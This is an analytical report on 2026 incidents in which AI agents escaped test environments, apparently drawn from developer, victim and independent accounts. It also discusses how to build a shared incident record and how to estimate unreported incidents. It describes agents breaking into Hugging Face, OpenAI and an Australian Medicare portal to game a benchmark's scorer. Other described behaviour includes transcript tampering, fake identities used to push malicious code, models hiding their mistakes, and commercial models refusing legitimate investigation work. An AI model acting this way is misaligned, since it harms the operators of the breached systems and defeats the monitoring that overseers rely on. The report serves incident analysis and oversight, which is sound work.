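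Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion publicly three days later. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from end to end, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. It did not suggest that a developer might have been testing its own models.

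On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in there had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which turned out to come from agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. While cleaning up, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in on its own systems. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this exchange his favourite detail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the events publicly on 21 July, under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address a security incident.

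The 19 July alert concerned the attack on OpenAI itself, and that attack had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its own monitors would have alerted it to the break-in that week if the agents had left its systems alone. Hugging Face may already have had a server address pointing to OpenAI in its evidence when it wrote that the model was unknown. A request about passwords led to the two companies' evidence being connected.

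OpenAI dates the companies' first communication to 17 July. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries Reuters' reporting, puts it on or around 20 July, citing Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI's date could be right if a routine customer query never reached Wolf. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't describe them.

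Hugging Face published its full reconstruction of the intrusion on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Part of the evidence came from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, from which Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs while fighting off the intrusion.

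Hugging Face first gave the attack data to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Few victims have the hardware and engineers to do that, and those without them would have been unable to continue the blocked work.

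A day later, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. But the bullets named Artifactory as the agents' way out, which Hugging Face had not done, and disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts on four services.

OpenAI spent over a month on the review behind its long August report, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but the report left some questions open. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, apparently to look for a way in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that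 two outside experts found this consistent with the agents' known behaviour, and that there was no evidence of a breach at that time. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. Its report does describe an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to search for a missing file, but the researchers thought the probing went further.

### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models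 worth about $400,000.

OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and why, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. The study excluded the earlier activity in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards and response, the company's repair plans, and whether the break-in belonged to a wider pattern.

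Those limits excluded nearly all of the DseWiki activity, the next month's big story, because it happened before the window opened. The window had an innocent reason to start on 26 June, the day agents took control of Artifactory, and there is no evidence that OpenAI chose the date to exclude anything. But the public learned about the wiki nine days after the investigators published, from people who had no access to OpenAI.

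OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues say their private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators kept the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't acknowledge, and they wrote that it hadn't.

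That statement can't cover softer kinds of influence. OpenAI gave feedback beyond its redactions, and the investigators edited their emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that they were aware developers might stop inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, and it is a reason to treat the report's praise for OpenAI more cautiously than its numbers.

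OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. About 1,200 of them used the main board, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was out of scope and unethical. This high rate is partly a selection effect, since the agents that found the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat on a task they couldn't do.

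The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). This was too much for them to read, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but can't rule them out, and they were worried that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators also made mistakes themselves. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in a project, but it was the name of an agent that was organising much of the work.

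They also depended on OpenAI for the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They didn't get a set that covered nearly everyone who had used the board until their third visit. To check that set, they drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. However, this check compared one OpenAI dataset with another. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report would have been thinner and based on a worse sample.

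### Where the three accounts differ

| Account | What it alone supplied | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own neglected alerts; logs from its servers and from the agents' outside base | Whose model it was, until OpenAI called |
| OpenAI | The warnings of May and June; the models' training history; the attack on its own systems | How much its agents had done elsewhere without its noticing |
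| METR and Redwood | How many agents used the board and joined the attack; a close reading of their reasoning; how many had tampered with their transcripts | Anything outside the agreed dates and questions |

All three agree that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym and had no particular wish to hurt Hugging Face. They disagree about what the agents hoped to find there. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. It could see what they took, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. OpenAI also says the models were looking for the solutions.

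Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, so they had little need to steal one. In their reasoning, they worried that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find other runs that would show what the scorer checked. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never implemented a transcript check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

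This version is the best supported, because it rests on what the agents wrote and because the theft story doesn't explain why agents that already had the answers would spend days looking for them. The investigators still hedge it with "seems", and the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive. Lemieux and Abouzeid seem right to use verbs like "wanted" only to report what an agent wrote in its reasoning, without claiming anything about its mental states.

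The disagreement affects what a developer should fix. Locking away the solutions would stop agents that are looking for them, but would do little about agents trying to work out how to fool a scorer. OpenAI's figures suggest that impossible tasks were a cause under either explanation. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing impossible tasks would probably help more than hiding the answers.

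OpenAI and the investigators describe the agents' tampering differently. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent appeared to run one command while the machine ran another. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered a log after the fact, and the investigators found no successful case of that either. But a reader who missed the trick in one of those transcripts would be wrong about what the agent did. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and the preparations were visible in the transcript. Even so, these cases are a reason to value logs like Hugging Face's, which were outside OpenAI's systems.

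### A government test with a known number of runs

Lemieux and Abouzeid report that between 25 and 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute ran agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access deliberately switched on. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case they invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the researchers think this is the only reason no harm followed.

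The institute started every run itself, so it could count the 112 in which nothing went wrong and calculate that something went wrong in about 8% of the 122 runs. The 19 actions can't be used to calculate this rate because some runs contained several. With so few runs, chance alone would allow a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%, but this estimate is still far more informative than anything that can be calculated from the German wiki or users' screenshots.

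The 8% can't be applied to ordinary use, because the institute chose the tasks and the level of access, and customers mostly ask for other things under other restrictions. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reported that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. That figure comes from the developer's own preliminary experiments, but even a much smaller effect would make the institute's rate useless as an estimate for customers.

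The fake identities also complicate the institute's position as an outsider, because its own test reached a real volunteer who had not agreed to take part. The institute was the operator in that event and, much like OpenAI in July, had all the transcripts and some reason to be embarrassed.

### Evaluators who stay

The METR and Redwood team negotiated access to one incident after it was over. In the autumn two companies agreed to give evaluators ongoing access. Anthropic, which had disclosed four incidents of its own over the summer, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

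OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

On paper, Anthropic's terms look stronger. An evaluator can refuse a request for delay, though one that hopes to renew its agreement probably won't refuse often. OpenAI's terms do seem to limit the company more than its July terms, which let it strike out anything non-public. Under both companies' terms, a lot depends on who decides whether a redaction is narrow or a fact is confidential, and the first serious disagreement will show more about this than the announcements do.

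Standing access should help most with timing. An evaluator who could see the alert of 27 June, and had no stake in finishing the test, could have asked why it was still running. But six people can't follow tens of thousands of agents, so they would have to rely on AI for much of the reading, as the July team did. They also need employees who will talk to them. According to the Associated Press, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, which is unlikely to encourage colleagues to talk.

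Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, which makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners get their powers from the law and the bank can't send them away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Voluntary arrangements like this cover only the companies willing to accept them. METR also has a part in both companies' arrangements, so its judgement and its need to stay on good terms with developers matter a lot.

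State attorneys general can investigate without a developer's invitation and demand records that OpenAI might never have offered to METR. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. But their job is to find out whether somebody broke the law, and they have no particular reason to publish what they learn in a form that other developers could use.

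## Merging the sources into one record

The OECD's incidents monitor has at least four entries for the July break-in at Hugging Face. The earliest, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is from 25 July. Two more followed on 28 July. *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) includes a victim at a cloud company, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) counts four further platforms and identifies the system as ChatGPT. *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), from 6 August, focuses on the agents' internal message board.

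In September the monitor made the opposite mistake and merged separate events. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) covers both the DseWiki affair and the Hugging Face attack in one entry, although the attack began almost three weeks after most of the wiki edits had stopped. Including the two entries that cover only the wiki, the monitor has at least seven entries for the two affairs. It probably counted each wave of coverage as a new event.

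The AI Incident Database stores reports and incidents separately. One incident holds several reports on the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, including the institute's own and stories by Reuters and the Washington Post. When another article appears, an editor can attach it to that incident without raising the incident count. A shared record needs the same two layers so that an editor who joins two reports by mistake can separate them without losing either.

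### What an entry has to contain

Sidhu and colleagues compared the reporting fields in the European Commission's templates for the AI Act, the OECD's common reporting framework of 29 criteria, and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They then wrote their own template.

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
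|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | How people were using it, its autonomy, other systems involved | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Model name and version; autonomy and tools are optional |
| The cause | What went wrong and the likely cause; the root cause can wait for the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the outset | Suspected factors, chosen from a list |
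| The people affected | Users | Users and others, including groups such as children or businesses | Severity, frequency and whether the harm can be remedied | Users and non-users, with numbers where possible |

These differences come from different ideas of what a report is for. An authority deciding whether to investigate needs to identify the product, and can find out the cause later. Researchers looking for patterns across hundreds of incidents need causes recorded in a standard form. The Commission's serial numbers would help identify a machine that a hospital has bought, but not an unreleased research model.

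The template by Sidhu and colleagues is the best starting point for a shared record. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and use separate fields for what the system did and the suspected causes. The template also defines an incident's end date, which the Commission leaves vague, as the day the contributing systems returned to normal.

It fits the agent incidents of 2026 less well in other respects. The list of harms runs from physical injury to damaged reputation but doesn't include unauthorised access to a computer, so the Hugging Face break-in would go under "other". The form requires the model's name and version and has no option to mark them unknown, and Hugging Face couldn't have supplied either on 16 July. It also has no field for the evidence behind a statement, so a victim reading its own logs and a blogger repeating a rumour could submit identical forms. A shared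 record should accept "unknown" in every field and require a source for every other entry.

Agents need further fields, because an agent incident is a sequence of steps in which any one may have gone wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list three kinds of information that investigators need:

- **Activity logs:** instructions, material that the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times of each.
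- **System documentation:** the exact model version, recent changes to it, and the settings that someone would need to rerun the event.
- **Tool information:** which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, what it did with them and what errors it met.

EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing it hidden instructions, shows why an incident record needs logs and the model's reasoning as well as public advisories. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the advisories describe what could happen. But outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The first would call for better separation of emails from instructions, and the second for a change in the model's behaviour. Only the logs and reasoning could show which happened.

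Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what an investigator needs when somebody attacks an agent. Their list includes what the agent wrote to and read from its memory, the messages it exchanged with other agents, and whose identity and permissions it was using at each step. It also includes the autonomy and tools the designers intended the agent to have, alongside those it actually used. That difference mattered at OpenAI, where agents used Artifactory as a message board.

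### Detail against confidentiality

Developers and users least want to share the logs that best explain an incident, because these may contain a customer's private documents, a company's trade secrets or working instructions for the attack. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include redacted logs, the model version and a description of the tools, while the developer keeps the full logs and gives them to investigators on request.

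This works only while the logs exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if it detected a violation of its rules. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even six months may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. Whoever runs the shared record should therefore be able to ask a developer to preserve its logs as soon as the first report arrives, before anyone has established what happened.

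Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that reports available to many people avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that several reports fall into each. An unusual combination of very fine categories identifies the company, but readers learn nothing useful if the categories are too coarse. For example, "Unauthorised access to an outside system" would cover both the attack on 41 Hugging Face servers and the use of an expired password that still worked.

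Broad categories also do little to hide a frontier developer's identity, because there are so few of these companies. A reader who learned that a large American developer's agent had entered a national health-statistics site in June could find the name with a search engine. A more realistic approach would be to keep two versions of each entry, a public one with whatever is already publicly known and a restricted one with the narrative and technical details. When outsiders publish a fact, it can move to the public version, since hiding it no longer protects anyone.

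The restricted version would become a target. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident at a company to force confidential details into a report. Somebody could also file many false reports, subtract them from the published totals and work out what a competitor had reported. Checking who submitted each report would make this second attack harder, but it would also make anonymous reporting harder.

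### Matching reports of one event

To match reports, an editor should first convert all times to one time zone, then compare which system the agent touched and when it was active, and look for text, file names or addresses that appear in both reports. The developer's name is weaker evidence of a match, since one company's agents may be working in thousands of places on the same day. A victim and a developer will usually describe an event in different words, but their evidence may contain the same server address, as Hugging Face's and OpenAI's did in July.

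The editor also has to decide how much activity makes one incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as one documented departure from a specified rule, by one agent or one coordinated group. If the departure continues or recurs within the incident, they call the repeats episodes and don't count them separately. Several incidents that share an organisation, an environment and a chronology form a complex. Under these definitions, the attack on Hugging Face is one incident within a larger OpenAI complex, regardless of how many servers the agents entered or how many articles journalists wrote about it.

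Counting incidents consistently is still difficult. Lemieux and Abouzeid give a total of 18 coded incidents, but their evidence table has 16 rows, one covering four incidents and another three, which adds up to at least 21. A supplementary inventory is supposed to reconcile the figures, but anyone who used only the table could easily report the wrong total. Every entry in a shared record should have its own ID, and any published count should list the IDs it includes.

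Sometimes the editor will still be unable to tell whether two reports describe the same event. The editor should link those entries as "possibly the same event" and record the reason, so that someone with better logs can settle the question. Forcing a yes or no would hide the possibility that the database's total is off by one.

### Grading the evidence

Lemieux and Abouzeid grade each incident on four dimensions.

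| Dimension | What the grader records |
|---|---|
| Setting | Use by customers, training or evaluation, a controlled simulation, or an economic experiment |
| Source | The developer itself, a government, an independent investigator, a victim, or a research study |
| Who acted | High, medium or low confidence that an autonomous agent carried out the actions |
| Why | High, medium or low confidence in the stated explanation |

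They allow high confidence in an explanation only if somebody has run a controlled comparison or independently corroborated the explanation. It is often easier to establish who acted, because the developer's logs record the commands.

Anthropic's four hacking incidents show why a record needs separate grades for what happened and why it happened. On 30 July the company described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model), partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Throughout, nobody doubted that Claude models had reached the real systems.

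If a database had filed the July version with a single grade of "high confidence", the explanation would have appeared as certain as the logs. Researchers counting causes would have put all the incidents under faulty test set-ups, and the September change would have looked like a correction to the facts. With separate grades for who acted and for the explanation, the first would have stayed high and only the explanation would have changed.

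Experiments can raise confidence in an explanation in ways that rereading transcripts can't. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when it saw additional signs that the attack was unauthorised, which suggests that the model responded to cues about permission in the set-up. When the company recreated the incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%, so the set-up alone can't account for all the behaviour. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are the right kind of evidence.

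A record can also mislead if it doesn't explain what a grade measures. The agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer received 8 out of 9 in the study of users' posts on X, the study's highest score. Lemieux and Abouzeid graded the same case "low" for both who acted and why, because an anonymous person had run the agent. Both grades are defensible because the first scale measures how clearly the published material shows scheming-like behaviour, while Lemieux and Abouzeid were also judging how certain anyone could be that no human had directed it.

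### Disagreement and updates

Pustozerova and colleagues remark that people involved in an incident may have different "realities" of what happened. This is partly true of motives and responsibility, but whether a file left a server is a question of fact. An entry should therefore give each source's version with its date, then the editor's judgement if the evidence supports one. When OpenAI identified its agents as the Hugging Face intruders, an editor following this rule would have kept Hugging Face's earlier "model unknown" alongside the identification, so that anyone studying delays could see how long Hugging Face had gone without knowing which model was involved.

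Sidhu and colleagues propose that the receiving body give each initial report a number, which the reporter then quotes in follow-up and final reports. This links one reporter's submissions, but a victim's report and the developer's would still have different numbers, so the coordinator (the body that receives and matches the reports) must also assign a number to the incident itself. If two incidents later turn out to be one, the old numbers should lead readers to the combined entry.

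Lemieux and Abouzeid mark a source's verdict on an agent's behaviour as unknown if the source doesn't express one. A shared record should likewise mark damage as unknown if a source doesn't report whether any occurred. A source that reports "no evidence of harm" may have examined the logs thoroughly, looked at a few of them, or had no logs to examine.

### The Australian health-data case

On 23 September 2026, Cable and colleagues reported that agents had probed the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics agency, without breaking in. The same day, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health-data portal. Because both accounts involved AI agents, Australian health statistics and the month of June, anyone matching headlines could reasonably have taken them for one event and concluded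 that either the researchers or the prime minister had the outcome wrong.

The Medicare and AIHW cases were different events. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, identified the target of the break-in as the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, a separate agency from the AIHW, runs it. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman, in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*, treated the two cases separately and reported the government as saying that agents had targeted the AIHW but, it believed, had not breached it.

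The two cases are nevertheless related. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. According to its timeline, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried the AIHW on 19 June, failed, and then turned to the Medicare portal.

It is less clear whether Cable and colleagues found this first attempt. The three attempted break-ins they found fell between 25 May and 21 June, and Whiteman and colleagues place two in May and only the AIHW attempt in June. If the range ends with the last attempt, the AIHW probing took place on 21 June, two days after the Medicare break-in, and was a separate visit. The aims also seem to differ. Information Age describes an attempt to get non-public medical data, whereas the agent that Cable and colleagues traced was trying to download a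 public file. After Cloudflare, a service that filters web traffic, blocked the download, the agent tested the site for a security flaw within minutes and later fetched the file from a server where the agency prepared its website.

There were therefore at least two events and probably three. OpenAI could settle the number by comparing its logs with the times of the public scans. Until it does, an editor should create one entry for the Medicare break-in and link the AIHW activity to it. The table shows how that entry might look.

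| Field | Entry | Sources and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 June 2026, about 4 to 5am in eastern Australia | Information Age, from the tabled documents; the AI Incident Database has 18 June |
| Target | Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by Services Australia | Agreed; ABC News called it a health department website |
| Model and operator | An internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards; OpenAI | Operator agreed; model name unknown |
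| Task | Looking up figures on medical spending in an internal evaluation | OpenAI and the Australian government |
| Actions | Made the server carry out instructions; read parts of program files and settings; listed files; created a test file | OpenAI's notice; Albanese also said that the agent had accessed public and non-public files |
| Personal data | No evidence of access | OpenAI's review; the government reported none |
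| Severity | Disputed | Albanese expressed "extreme concern"; Defence Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" |
| Developer's discovery | By 12 August | Tabled documents; OpenAI also said August |
| Notice to the victim | 10 September, to a public mailbox | Agreed |
| Who acted | High confidence | OpenAI's admission; Services Australia confirmed the flaw |
| Why | Low to medium confidence | OpenAI's explanation; no public transcript |
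| Linked events | Failed attempt at the AIHW on 19 June; probing of the AIHW, probably on 21 June | Possibly the same event |

The conflicting dates are due to time zones. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the break-in under 18 June, and 4am on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time and in California. Without the time zone, an automated matcher might count two break-ins.

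A matcher relying on the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) could attach the Medicare story to the website of the Department of Health in the state of Victoria. Albanese named that department among three other government bodies that agents might have affected, but nobody had established that its site was breached.

The disagreement about severity is more substantial. According to Whiteman and colleagues, Marles said that nobody had compromised the system in any way. But OpenAI acknowledged in its notice that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, which security specialists would normally call a compromise. Marles may have meant Medicare as a whole, since Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise to the network. The entry should include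 both ministers' statements and OpenAI's technical description, which will be more useful than the statements to somebody running a similar server.

The officials' accounts of the delay are probably consistent, because they describe different recipients. Albanese complained that the responsible minister had heard five days after OpenAI's email, and the tabled documents show that his own office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard after nine. OpenAI itself noted the break-in 54 days after it happened, by which time a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of it. OpenAI then waited another 29 days to send the email.

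OpenAI sent its email under the heading "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia saw it a day later and began by checking that the flaw was real. A standard form stating at the top that an agent had already used the flaw might have reached senior staff sooner.

More articles wouldn't necessarily strengthen the entry. The database had attached five reports to the case, but the Reuters and CNN stories rely mainly on the same statements by Albanese, Marles and OpenAI. An editor should count original sources. For the actions inside the portal there are essentially two, OpenAI's logs and Services Australia's investigation, and the investigation began because of the logs.

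Two published lists each cover half of the affair. The AI Incident Database records the Medicare break-in but doesn't include the AIHW among the organisations affected. Lemieux and Abouzeid record the probing of the AIHW but have no row for Medicare, perhaps because they excluded incidents known only through the press. A hasty comparison of the lists might count one match where there are none, which would affect any estimate of how many incidents both lists have missed.

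### Estimating what nobody has reported

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population from two incomplete counts. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of all the fish. The Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen worked with marked plaice in the 1890s, and in 1930 the American ornithologist Frederick Lincoln estimated the number of ducks in North America from leg bands that hunters returned. In 1949 Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming applied the same reasoning to births and deaths in India, comparing the official register with a house-to-house survey.

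For AI incidents, one list could be what developers disclose and the other what outsiders find. Take invented figures. Developers disclose 24 incidents, outsiders find 15, and 6 appear on both lists. Developers have therefore disclosed 6 of the outsiders' 15 finds, or 40%. If that share holds for all incidents, the 24 disclosures are 40% of the total:

*24 × 15 / 6 = 60 incidents*

The two lists together contain 33 different incidents (24 + 15 − 6), which leaves about 27 of the estimated 60 unseen. Even in ideal conditions, an overlap of only 6 makes this estimate very uncertain, and a standard approximation puts the total between the 33 already seen and roughly 80. There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for AI incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the unseen part the "dark figure", a term from criminology, and list known undercounts but don't estimate its size.

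The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. AI incidents violate this assumption because developers sometimes disclose an event after outsiders have exposed it, as OpenAI did with DseWiki. Suppose there are still 60 incidents and the lists are the same length, but developers mostly disclose what outsiders have already found, so the overlap rises to 12.

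| | Disclosed by developers | Found by outsiders | On both lists | Seen altogether | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 24 | 15 | 6 | 33 | 60 |
| Disclosure follows exposure | 24 | 15 | 12 | 27 | 30 |

The record now contains fewer incidents than before, and 33 of the 60 are still missing. But the estimated total has halved to 30, so with 27 incidents the record looks 90% complete. Under the formula, the larger overlap implies that developers disclose 80% of all incidents, when they have only been quick to confirm those that were already public.

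Analysts can use dates to correct part of this error. If six of the 12 shared incidents reached the developers' list only because outsiders had published them, an analyst would remove those six from that list. This leaves 18 disclosures and an overlap of 6, for an estimate of 18 × 15 / 6 = 45. This works only if the record shows when each party first disclosed the event and to whom. The record should include confidential notices. For example, OpenAI had emailed Services Australia before Cable and colleagues published, so that disclosure wasn't a response to their study, whatever its faults.

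When the overlap is small, a single misfiled case like the Australian one could change the estimated total considerably. In the first example, one false match would raise the overlap to 7 and reduce the estimate from 60 to about 51. One missed match would reduce the overlap to 5 and raise the estimate to 72.

Comparing different groups of outsiders has the same weakness. Most people who looked for further agent message boards in September began with text from DseWiki, so they tended to find the same sites. Their overlap would suggest that few sites remained undiscovered, but *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents*, a follow-up by the security research team Zenity Labs, then reported about 1,000 more messages on four additional services.

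A third list helps if it comes from a different kind of source. With three lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly each pair of lists is related and adjust the estimated total, although they still have to make an assumption about the incidents missing from all three. Users' posts might serve as the third list. News databases would be a poorer choice because many of their entries come from developers' announcements and outsiders' reports.

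No adjustment of this sort can recover events that only insiders could see. Suppose that, besides the 60 incidents, another 100 took place entirely within developers' own systems and the developers disclosed none of them. The lists would still have 24 and 15 entries with 6 in common, so the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 160. OpenAI's first misalignment reports include events that nobody outside the company could have found, such as summaries in which its models wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes.

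It is better to separate the two kinds of incident before calculating. If 10 of the developers' 24 disclosures concerned purely internal events, the other 14 would give an estimate of 14 × 15 / 6 = 35 incidents that outsiders had some chance of noticing. For the internal events, these lists would support only a minimum of 10. Adding the two gives a minimum of 45, which is lower than 60 but doesn't depend on developers being equally open about both kinds.

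Developers could produce much better figures for the internal part. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. If the company chose those samples at random, multiplying the number of detections by five would give an estimate of the total. That estimate would still omit whatever the monitors failed to recognise. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts, for example, missed one of the four hacking incidents.

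Capture-recapture could help with that last problem if two teams searched the same transcripts. A developer's staff and an outside evaluator would each list the incidents they found without seeing the other's list, so neither list would influence the other. Both teams would have a chance to find every incident, and the developer would know how many transcripts they had searched. The teams would still tend to find the same obvious cases, which would make the estimate of total incidents too low.

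## Why developers hold reports back

Only the developer can report failures that stay inside its own systems, and few of those failures meet the legal thresholds for reporting, so the company usually decides whether to publish an embarrassing failure. Some companies may publish on principle, but executives and lawyers also weigh how much each option would hurt the company. A simple calculation helps show when they will prefer silence and what might change their minds.

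### Publishing now or being found out later

Suppose a developer learns that its agents did something they shouldn't have. Publishing now costs D, which covers bad headlines, regulators' questions and perhaps a lawsuit. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out. If somebody does, the company pays F, which is normally larger than D because it now has to explain the silence as well as the incident. If q is the probability of being found out, silence costs q × F on average, and a company that cares only about these costs will publish when

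*q × F > D*

In an invented example, a company loses D = 10 if it publishes a report and F = 30 if it stays silent and the incident is discovered. It publishes if q, the chance of discovery, is above 10/30, or one third. If q is 20%, the average loss from silence is 6, which is less than 10, so the company keeps quiet. If q is 50%, the average loss rises to 15, and the company publishes.

A company that publishes its incidents also looks worse than competitors that publish nothing, even if they have had just as many. If that comparison adds 5 to D, bringing it to 15, the threshold rises to one half. The company would then keep secret an incident with a 40% chance of coming out, which it would otherwise have published.

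| Situation | D | F | Company reports if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Rivals stay silent | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| Rivals stay silent, but the report is confidential | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Rivals stay silent, and concealment brings a heavier penalty | 15 | 60 | 25% |

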